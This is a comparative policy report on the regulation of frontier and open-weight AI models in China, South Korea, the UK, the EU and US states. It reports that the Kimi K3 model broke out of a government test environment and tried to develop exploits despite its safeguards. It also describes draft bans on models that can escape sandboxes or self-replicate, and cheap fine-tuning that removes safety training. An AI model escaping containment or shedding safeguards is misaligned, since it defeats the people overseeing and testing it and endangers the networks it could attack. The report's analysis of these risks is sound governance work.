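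Democrats can pass a bill in the House next year without Republican votes. In the Senate, most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they will need at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto the bill. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a law that preserves stricter state rules would not provide one. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January, before the new Congress meets.

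## What have other countries chosen?

China reviews generative AI services before companies may open them to the public. South Korea sets safety duties for the largest models, using the same compute threshold as the US states, but has suspended most fines. The United Kingdom has no binding rules for model developers and tests their models by agreement.

| Regime | Who is covered | What is due before release | Who enforces it | Models with public weights |
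|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures, in force since August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | No specific rule; publishing weights alone probably doesn't trigger the duties |
| China's draft export controls of October 2026 | Exporters of the most advanced AI technology | A licence; registration until the final list takes effect | Ministry of Commerce | Automatic licences for most open releases; a ban for models with strong hacking abilities |
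| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and mitigation, which continue throughout the system's life | Ministry of Science and ICT | No open-weight model is publicly known to reach the threshold |
| United Kingdom | Developers that agree to testing | Nothing compulsory | No regulator; the AI Security Institute runs tests | No specific rule |

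### China's review before a public launch

China has no general AI law, although the State Council has planned one since 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The main rules for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures, which seven national authorities issued jointly in July 2023. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes them as a binding administrative measure. The lead authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content.

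China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, text in AGORA) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not apply to a company or university that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

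The final wording makes little difference in practice, although it looks narrower than the April 2023 draft, which required an assessment for every public service (Library of Congress, 2023). In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found that the filing rules apply to all public-facing AI services, wherever the developer is based.

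A company in China usually begins with the algorithm filing, which is done online and is largely a formality. For a public chatbot, the authorities then ask for a large-model filing, which is much harder. The company submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives accounts to the provincial cyberspace office so that officials can test the model before launch, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. If officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again.

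No published regulation describes this second procedure in full, and scholars have disagreed about whether it amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms only had to register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. A company can't formally fail, but it can spend a long time testing and retraining its model, and it can't launch in the meantime.

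By August 2024, 190 models had completed China's large-model filing. The country's algorithm register is much bigger, with 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, but it also includes recommendation and search tools, and most of its entries did not need the testing required for the large-model filing. The CAC publishes each algorithm's name, type, owner, purpose and filing number in batches of Word documents, but not the technical details or test results. A Californian developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments but does not need approval.

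The company's duties continue after launch. If a model produces illegal content, the company must stop it, retrain the model or otherwise correct the fault, and report to the authorities. It must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. The authorities can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections, and can have foreign services blocked. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores won't list a new AI app without a filing number.

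### What the Chinese tests measure

A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, describes the tests. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators treat it as the benchmark for the large-model filing. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists 31 risks in five groups. Companies need a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

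| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, pornography or false information | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 |
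| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The whole set must contain at least 2,000, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. The company must update the questions at least once a month.

To pass, a model must keep at least 90% of its sampled answers free of all 31 risks. The company measures this before any filter removes or changes an answer. The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a model that fails on 10% of them will do much better in ordinary conversation.

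The standard is designed to keep a model from scoring well by refusing to discuss anything political. The company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and beliefs.

The standard also covers training data. Before collecting from a website or other source, a company checks a random sample, and it must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must filter the data it collects and respect websites' instructions to crawlers.

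None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. An answer that explained how to culture a pathogen might count as endangering national security, or as content that another law prohibits, but the standard doesn't require any test questions on that subject. A model could therefore pass this test without meeting the biological part of the EU's Code of Practice.

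Enforcement is also uncertain. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Pi and colleagues question whether officials can verify such detailed submissions.

### Does publishing weights trigger the review?

The Interim Measures don't mention model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the rules apply to both open and closed models. That is true of a chatbot built on either, but it leaves unclear whether a developer that only uploads weights, and runs no chatbot, has to file.

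The wording suggests that the rule doesn't cover publishing weights. AGORA's text defines the regulated activity as using generative AI to provide a content-generation service to the public. When a developer puts weights on a download site, the person who downloads and runs them generates the content, not the developer. If that person opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, the chatbot needs the assessment and filing.

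A regulator that wanted to review open-weight releases could argue that the Measures allow it. They cover services provided through APIs "and other means", and Pi and colleagues describe the large-model filing as a check on models before or as they reach the public or third-party developers. But this would stretch the text, and the major Chinese developers provide little evidence either way because they also run their own chatbots. DeepSeek, for example, first appeared in the register in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous, but it would have had to file for its chatbot in any case.

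This regime is poorly suited to downloadable models. For models that run on a user's own device, the standard requires the company to activate the service through an official channel, install a module that checks answers against a keyword list, keep safety logs, and send updates when the device goes online. A phone manufacturer can do all this, but a developer can't do it for a stranger who downloads only the weights.

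Chinese courts have instead focused on the business that deploys an open model. In February 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a platform that let users generate images with LoRA models, small add-on files that adapt an existing model. Users had made pictures of Ultraman, a fictional superhero to which the plaintiff held exclusive rights. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, the court held that the platform was a generative AI service provider and had failed in its duty of care. The court gave weight to the platform having modified an open-source model for specific uses and earned money from the results. The original developer of the open model faced much less legal risk.

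### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries made the country's first formal proposal aimed at model weights. They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. These controls would apply to exports from mainland China, whereas the Interim Measures apply to services within it.

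As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a model's weights, source code and training techniques would need an export licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

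The compute condition currently covers no Chinese models, because the largest Chinese training runs use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold is 10^26. The parameter condition matters more, because Chinese developers are short of chips and often build mixture-of-experts models, which need little training compute for their size. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion total parameters and, as its name indicates, 95 billion active ones. It would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold, but it is well over the parameter limit. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters.

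Developers can avoid the parameter condition by building a model just below the limit. The ranking condition would be harder to avoid or even to predict, because the draft names no ranking body and published rankings often differ.

China's commerce ministry says it doesn't want to end open releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt. New open-source releases would get "automatic" licences that let an export go ahead as soon as the company registers it, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. Foreign customers could use the models through apps and APIs without a licence. But *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, with automatic licences possible where the Chinese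 company owns the servers.

It is unclear how automatic these licences will be. Colville points out in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for granting them for technology exports. For imported goods, an automatic licence usually takes ten working days. Colville expects the ministries to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but notes that they would gain a way to delay or block one whenever they chose.

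Automatic licences would cover only technologies on the restricted list. The draft also has a prohibited list, which includes AI with a high success rate at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. The ministry evidently regards an open release as an export, since it offers licences for one. Under the draft, a Chinese developer therefore could not lawfully publish the weights of a model with these abilities. Neither the AI Act nor the US state laws contain such a ban.

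The proposal resembles an idea that Chinese scholars had already put forward. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court. For basic open-source technology, developers would only have to file with the authorities. Frontier technology would face security assessments and export controls, and developers would generally keep the most sensitive technology closed.

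The controls are still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

Some developers have already changed what they publish. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that in November, Alibaba announced its newest Qwen model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their models' offensive hacking abilities. The draft probably contributed, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Earlier in the year, Alibaba had kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, most likely to sell access through its own cloud, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Z.ai carried out security reviews before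 it released a model's weights in August, two months before the draft appeared.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides it into transparency rules for generative AI, safety rules for frontier models, and broader duties for "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields. Of these, the safety rules are closest to the European and American laws on general-purpose models.

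The safety duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act apply to "high-performance" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^26 cumulative FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the ministry's draft safety notice combines this threshold with further risk-based criteria, so compute alone may not always determine whether a system is covered. The Act can also apply to a foreign company whose conduct affects the Korean market.

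An operator has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a process for managing incidents, and submit the results to South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT within set deadlines. These duties resemble the EU's for models with systemic risk, but the compute threshold is ten times higher.

According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a system that is both high-performance and high-impact is subject to both sets of duties. For example, a company that used a frontier model for a high-impact medical service would also need a plan to protect users, a way for people to supervise and intervene, and records of its safety measures.

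Public weights have hardly become an issue under Korea's safety rules, because no open-weight model is known to reach the threshold. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model that does, Korea's rules will have the same problem as other countries' rules. They impose duties that last for a system's whole life, which can only work if somebody still controls the system.

A developer that skips its risk assessment in 2026 is violating the Act but will probably not be investigated or fined. Companies asked the government to suspend the duties. It refused but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* had already announced a grace period of at least one year for fines. The US International Trade Administration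 says the ministry is also generally deferring investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations.

South Korea's maximum fine will be 30 million won (roughly $20,000) even after the grace period, which could end in early 2027, and the authorities will prefer to order corrections first, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. California's maximum is about 50 times higher. For a large developer, the only real sanctions in South Korea are correction orders and the publicity they bring.

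### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

Britain has no law that requires developers to test general-purpose models or publish information about them. The government set up the AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute depends on developers' cooperation for access to a model before its release, as CAISI does in the United States.

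It doesn't need that cooperation for an open-weight model once the files are public. In summer 2026, American and British government testers examined leading Chinese models and rated their offensive hacking abilities well below those of the best American ones. Their analysis, quoted by Webster, also found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 also broke out of one of the institute's test environments, although it didn't try to get into other companies' websites. These findings are useful to anyone who defends a network, but if testing starts only after the weights are public, the results come too late to affect the release.

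Since February 2024, the British government has required its central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. Pi and colleagues counted about 80 records by 2025. Each is far more detailed than an entry in China's register, but nobody reviews them for approval, and a department that fails to publish one faces no penalty. The scheme places no duty on the companies that develop the underlying models.

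In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues expected a British AI bill that year, probably similar in some ways to the EU's Act. The government still hasn't introduced one. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

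On 30 November, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Even if governments sign it, the compact would bind developers only where national law put it into effect, so Britain would still need its own statute. If ministers wait for the G20 to finish, British developers could have no binding duties until 2028 or later.

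### What each government fears most

More than half of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard concern harmful content, such as political, obscene, false or discriminatory material, so its tests check a model's output. British and American government testers worry more about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so they test a model's capabilities, for example whether it can break into a computer when given the tools.

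A pass mark of 90% makes sense only for tests of failures that the company can correct afterwards. If a chatbot gives an offensive answer to one provocative question in ten, the company can apologise and improve it. But if a model refuses to help with a biological weapon nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting an answer, and one good answer may be enough.

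China's fear of harmful content also helps explain why it has largely left open weights alone. Webster thinks officials are confident they can control what people say online in China, because the large platforms verify identities and monitor posts. Running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, so a dissident with a downloaded model is not much of a threat. The CAC can achieve most of what it wants by supervising the services that ordinary people use.

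Hacking is different, because an attacker can run a Chinese model abroad, where the CAC has no authority, and use it against Chinese networks. Supervising domestic chatbots can't prevent that, so regulators have to act before the weights leave the developer. The draft export ban would let them do so.

Chinese officials increasingly worry about loss of control as well. The national AI safety framework covers this risk, along with weapons of mass destruction and the misuse of open-source models, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In May 2026 three Chinese authorities issued a policy that requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Tests under that standard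 could be much closer to the British and American tests than anything in the current filing process.

South Korea's Act is less specific about which risks it targets. It covers models based on their size and leaves operators to identify the risks. Its exceptions to the grace period concern harm that has already happened, such as deaths. The government's priorities will become clearer when it decides which risk assessments to reject.

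These differences make it hard for one country to rely on another's tests. British officials can learn almost nothing from a Chinese filing number about whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and a British hacking evaluation doesn't cover what the model says about separatism, which Chinese officials want to know. The independent checks in Burnham's proposed compact would need a shared list of dangers to test for. Hacking and loss of control are the most likely candidates, since Chinese and Western governments now worry about both.

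## Do open-weight models get lighter duties?

Some open-weight models get lighter duties in the EU, where a developer that gives away a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from three administrative duties. California and New York have no such exemption. Illinois probably doesn't either, since Morrison Foerster describe its act as modelled largely on the other two. In these states, a developer's duties depend on training compute and revenue, regardless of whether the model's weights are public.

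Many open-weight models don't get the EU exemption because their licences don't qualify, and a model that poses systemic risk can't get it under any licence.

### What the EU exemption removes

The first two columns of answers are for general-purpose models without systemic risk.

| Duty under the AI Act | Open-source model | Other open-weight model | Any open-weight model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
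| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream providers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) justifies the exemption partly by the transparency of open release. Two duties remain because that transparency doesn't extend to the training data. Someone who downloads a model can't tell from the weights which websites the developer copied, or whether the developer respected their owners' reservations of rights.

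Publishing a model's weights also doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer of a model with systemic risk has every duty in the table, including documentation. If the Commission designates an open-source model as posing systemic risk after its release, the developer loses the exemption and has to produce documentation that wasn't required before, so keeping good records from the start would be wise.

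The exemption saves developers less work than the table suggests. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, along with the technical means of building it into other products. The developer would have put much of this in its documentation for downstream providers anyway.

The AI Office loses more information under the exemption, because the conditions don't require an exempt developer to publish its training compute, energy use or test results, which the technical documentation would otherwise include. The Office may therefore know least about exempt developers' models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. It can still request information, but only if it has a reason to ask.

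### Conditions on licences and money

The licence must grant everyone the right to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If it withholds any of these rights, the developer loses the whole exemption.

Access must be free. The developer may verify users' identities for safety or security, but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin. The developer may also require users to give credit and to pass the model on only under the same or comparable terms. If the licence has no such sharing condition, users must be free to sell modified versions as closed products.

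The guidelines name several terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on redistribution;
- an extra licence for companies with more than a certain number of users;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

The Commission allows a developer to forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, allows no limits on the field of use. A licence that forbids weapons research could therefore count as open source under the EU's rules but not under the Initiative's definition.

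The developer also must not make money from access to the model. Charging commercial users counts as monetisation even if everyone else gets the model free, and so does offering the model solely through a free website that carries advertisements. Collecting personal data counts too, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. A developer that asks for an email address before each download and then sends marketing to those addresses would lose the exemption.

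A developer can still publish the weights freely and sell an optional hosted service or a premium version with extra tools. The Commission also disregards payments between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten staff and very low turnover or assets.

### Three licences put to the test

In January 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. The most common licence, used by 223 of them, was Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. It grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model, and its conditions mainly concern redistribution, such as keeping copyright notices. Apache 2.0 therefore passes the licence test, but the developer must still publish the required information and must not charge for access.

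Most of Alibaba's Qwen models use Apache 2.0, but Alibaba has also published a separate usage policy that neither the models' documentation nor their licences mention. Chae and colleagues doubt that such policies bind anyone, because the licence has already granted the rights that the policy would limit. If the policy doesn't bind users, it doesn't restrict the licence, which helps Alibaba's case for the exemption.

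It is uncertain whether BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022, qualifies for the exemption. Its licence forbids, among other things, exploiting children, giving medical advice, and distributing generated text without saying that a machine wrote it. The Commission would probably accept the first restriction. But the ban on medical advice applies even to a hospital that has tested the model carefully, and the disclosure rule applies even to harmless text such as product descriptions, so neither is clearly proportionate. A developer that wants both the exemption and some control over use would be safer with a short list of dangerous uses.

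Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does not qualify for the exemption. It allows most companies to use the models commercially, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Although this restriction affects only a handful of companies, it disqualifies every model under the licence. The licence makes no difference for the 405-billion-parameter version because that model is above the threshold for systemic risk. The 70-billion-parameter version took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below that threshold, so an Apache licence could have spared Meta the documentation it must now have ready by August 2027.

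A model labelled with a permissive licence can still carry restrictions from the model it was built on. DeepSeek released some small models made by training other companies' open-weight models on its own model's outputs. Chae and colleagues report that these are subject to both the permissive MIT licence and the original model's licence, so Meta's restrictions still apply to any built on Llama.

Of the 500 models, 75 had no explicit licence, so their developers would struggle to show that they had granted the four rights. But many popular downloads are too small or specialised for the AI Act to cover, so their developers don't need the exemption.

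### Openness in the state laws

California's chapter on frontier models, in the text from the Emerging Technology Observatory, mentions the open-source community only as one of the groups a state department must consult when reviewing the law's definitions. The amended RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Assembly (2026), doesn't mention openness. It exempts only academic research at universities and Empire AI, a public research consortium. A New York university could publish a frontier model without any duties under the act, but its exemption would come from being a university rather than from publishing the model.

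Under these laws, releasing a model for free doesn't reduce a developer's duties. A non-profit with little revenue has only the basic duties, but so does a start-up with equally little revenue that keeps its weights secret. A large company that publishes the weights of a frontier model must issue the same transparency report as for a closed one, because letting others copy and modify a model counts as deployment.

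New York's law may be harder for developers of open-weight models to avoid, because it also covers frontier models that merely operate in the state. Once developers publish the weights, they can't stop people in New York from running them, whereas a company with a closed model can refuse customers there.

Two provisions have less effect on open-weight models. The safety framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so a developer no longer has to protect a model's weights once it has published them. A developer must also report unauthorised access to or modification of weights if a death or injury results, but a permissive licence authorises anyone to download and alter the model. If a modification breached a more restrictive licence and led to a death, the state could argue that the modification was unauthorised.

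So far, this is largely hypothetical, because no open-weight model is publicly known to be large enough for the state laws to cover it.

### Who answers for a modified copy?

In the EU, a developer that uploads its model's weights to someone else's site remains the model's provider, so Hugging Face doesn't take on Alibaba's duties by hosting a Qwen model. A company that downloads and adjusts the model usually has no duties as a model provider, but it must follow the separate rules for AI systems if it sells a product built on the model. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the company can also be liable for harm under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

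When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, it is less obvious who has modified the model. The Commission decides case by case, and control over the weights is an important factor. This factor usually favors treating the original developer as the modifier, since the customer never holds the weights.

A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. The guidelines let developers stay out of the EU by clearly excluding distribution and use there, including in other companies' products. If a German firm then builds such a model into a chatbot and sells the chatbot in the EU, the Commission regards the firm as the model's provider. The firm would have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen. It also couldn't rely on the open-source exemption, which doesn't cover licences that restrict where a model can be used.

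### The EU's one-third rule

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification is only an indicator of such a change.

For a model with 70 billion parameters that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold is one-third of that amount, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm that fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of its own text uses 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.07% of the original training compute. The firm would need to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

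The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more computation on a larger model, and it wanted to treat large and small models equally. It accepts that few modifications exceed the limit today but expects more to do so as companies spend more on them.

A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative. It could presumably use the open-source exemption if it published the modified model on qualifying terms.

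Modifiers face much heavier duties if the original model posed systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, these duties apply once the modification uses about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than it takes to train a model with systemic risk from scratch. Few companies other than large developers could afford that.

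### When the original's compute is unknown

A modifier that doesn't know how much compute went into training the original model must first try to estimate it. If it can't, the Commission replaces the original's compute with one of the Act's thresholds. The cutoff is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

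For the 70-billion-parameter model, the substitute threshold is 63 times lower than the real one. The firm that used 10 billion tokens would still be well below it, but would reach it at about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Companies that build on a model can therefore face extra duties because its developer keeps the training figures secret. The Code of Practice does little to prevent this, because its standard form for downstream providers doesn't include the compute or the number of training tokens. Exempt open-source developers don't have to provide the form, although many publish the figures anyway.

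### What the one-third rule misses

Gomes argues that the most dangerous modifications need almost no computation. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. With 500-token examples and five training passes, doing the same to the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 10^16 FLOP, roughly one 200-millionth of the EU's threshold.

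The Commission could reply that the legal test is whether a change is significant, and that compute is only an indicator. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may well pose a significantly different risk. But under this reading, every hobbyist who uploaded an uncensored model could become a provider, and the Commission says that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional cases. Requiring these hobbyists to have a copyright policy would also do little for safety.

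The original developer is better placed to deal with the problem. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that a developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, such as the removal of refusals, and include them in its risk assessment. But the duty to assess these effects covers only models with systemic risk, so nobody has to assess what a small modification could do to other models.

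The rule also doesn't address modifications made in sequence. Three companies could each add training worth a quarter of the original model's compute, one after another. Their combined training would equal three-quarters of the original compute, but no company would have passed a third on its own.

There is another gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission counts the compute used to train inherited weights towards a new model's total. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the modification used less than a third of the original's compute, so under the one-third indicator the company isn't a provider and has no duty to notify anyone. The same can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. In these cases the Commission would have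 good reason to set the indicator aside and rely on the change in systemic risk.

### Can a fine-tuner become a frontier developer?

The state laws have no one-third rule, but they count later fine-tuning towards a model's compute. It is therefore unclear whether a small company could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's frontier model.

Opponents of the Illinois bill said it could apply to smaller companies that adapt open-source models. One argued that these companies "typically fall into" the bill's definition, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The argument has some basis, because a fine-tuned frontier model is still a frontier model, and the company that fine-tuned it has in some sense trained it.

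California and New York laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. If a company spends 4.2 × 10^21 operations modifying a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26, it has used only the 4.2 × 10^21. On this reading, the company has no duties as a frontier developer, even if it publishes a version that no longer refuses anything. The laws are too new for courts to have settled whether this reading is correct.

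Under this more natural reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report. If a company takes another developer's open-weight model, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model, but neither company has itself used more than 10^26 operations. Legislators could close this gap by making a company responsible when its own training takes a model over the threshold.

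### Should open models have lighter duties?

One of the better arguments for lighter duties is that public weights allow outside scrutiny. Researchers can repeat a developer's tests, look for hidden faults and study how the model works without asking permission.

But developers that publish a model's weights don't always explain the model well. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a model card, the page that describes a model to its users, but only 376 had any fields on safety. Many safety sections warned generally that the model may produce harmful content, without describing how the developer had tested the model. Developers also rarely disclosed in a standard way whether a model had been trained on another model's outputs. The most popular models were no better documented than the others.

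This is a good reason to change the conditions of the EU exemption. The Commission could ask exempt developers to publish their training compute and main test results, as many already do. That would take little work, and the AI Office could then see which models are close to the threshold. Companies that fine-tune a model could also apply the real one-third line instead of the much lower substitute.

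Open models plausibly benefit the economy, but the benefit is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission study that valued open science at €65 billion to €95 billion a year for the EU economy, and another that attributed about 2.2% of national income in the long run to open-source software. They acknowledge that few studies cover open-weight models specifically. The benefits may not fully carry over to these models, because a business can read and correct open-source software line by line but can't do that with weights.

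A related argument for lighter duties is that they help competition. A small developer that earns nothing from its model has less money for lawyers, and a start-up can build a product on free weights without depending on a rival's API. The EU exemption helps only modestly with small developers' legal costs.

Gomes is more concerned about countries that can't train large models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, according to research the paper cites, and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs. In other countries, an open-weight model may be the only alternative to sending data to a foreign company. If governments restrict open models without offering a substitute, Gomes expects people to turn to unsupervised tools, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules.

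The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff used forbidden AI tools. Both show that people get around bans, but neither concerns a restriction on open weights. The argument also applies more to bans than to paperwork. If the EU abolished its exemption, a developer could still publish the same model after writing two more documents and perhaps appointing a representative.

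The main argument against lighter duties is that a developer can't undo an open release. Özcan and colleagues add that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that ordinary tests often miss the change. Licences offer little protection; Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's Llama for military purposes although its licence forbade it.

Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness, because researchers have also removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. That is true, but a company that runs such a service can inspect the training data and close the account, while it has no such control over a downloaded copy. A release cannot be undone, which is a strong reason to test more carefully beforehand but has little bearing on whether a developer should appoint a representative in the EU.

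Özcan and colleagues would therefore tie openness to assessed risk. Developers could release models openly when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and would otherwise restrict access or keep the weights private. This would be much better than a compute threshold at catching a small model that had learned dangerous skills from a larger one. It would also let developers release a large but harmless model with fewer conditions.

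A university group may not be able to pay for a safety assessment. Developers also disagree about what is safe. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A cheaper approach would be to compare each new model's dangerous capabilities with those of a few models that are already public, and require a full assessment only if the new model scores higher. Regulators would have to keep the comparison models fixed, because otherwise each slightly more dangerous release would become the standard for the next.

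## Which duties can be met once weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still document the model and test it before release as thoroughly as a closed one. Once other people have copies, though, the developer can't see how they use the model, and can't correct, withdraw or switch off those copies. Most of the laws impose the same duties whether a model stays on the developer's servers or anyone can download it.

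| Duty | Can the developer meet it for copies it doesn't hold? | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Works as written | Publish it with the weights and keep it up to date |
| Pre-release testing | Works only before release | Test versions with the safeguards removed |
| Safeguards | Work only before release | Keep dangerous material out of the training data; users can remove most other safeguards |
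| Monitoring of use | Cannot be met | Watch its own hosted service and the modified versions that people post |
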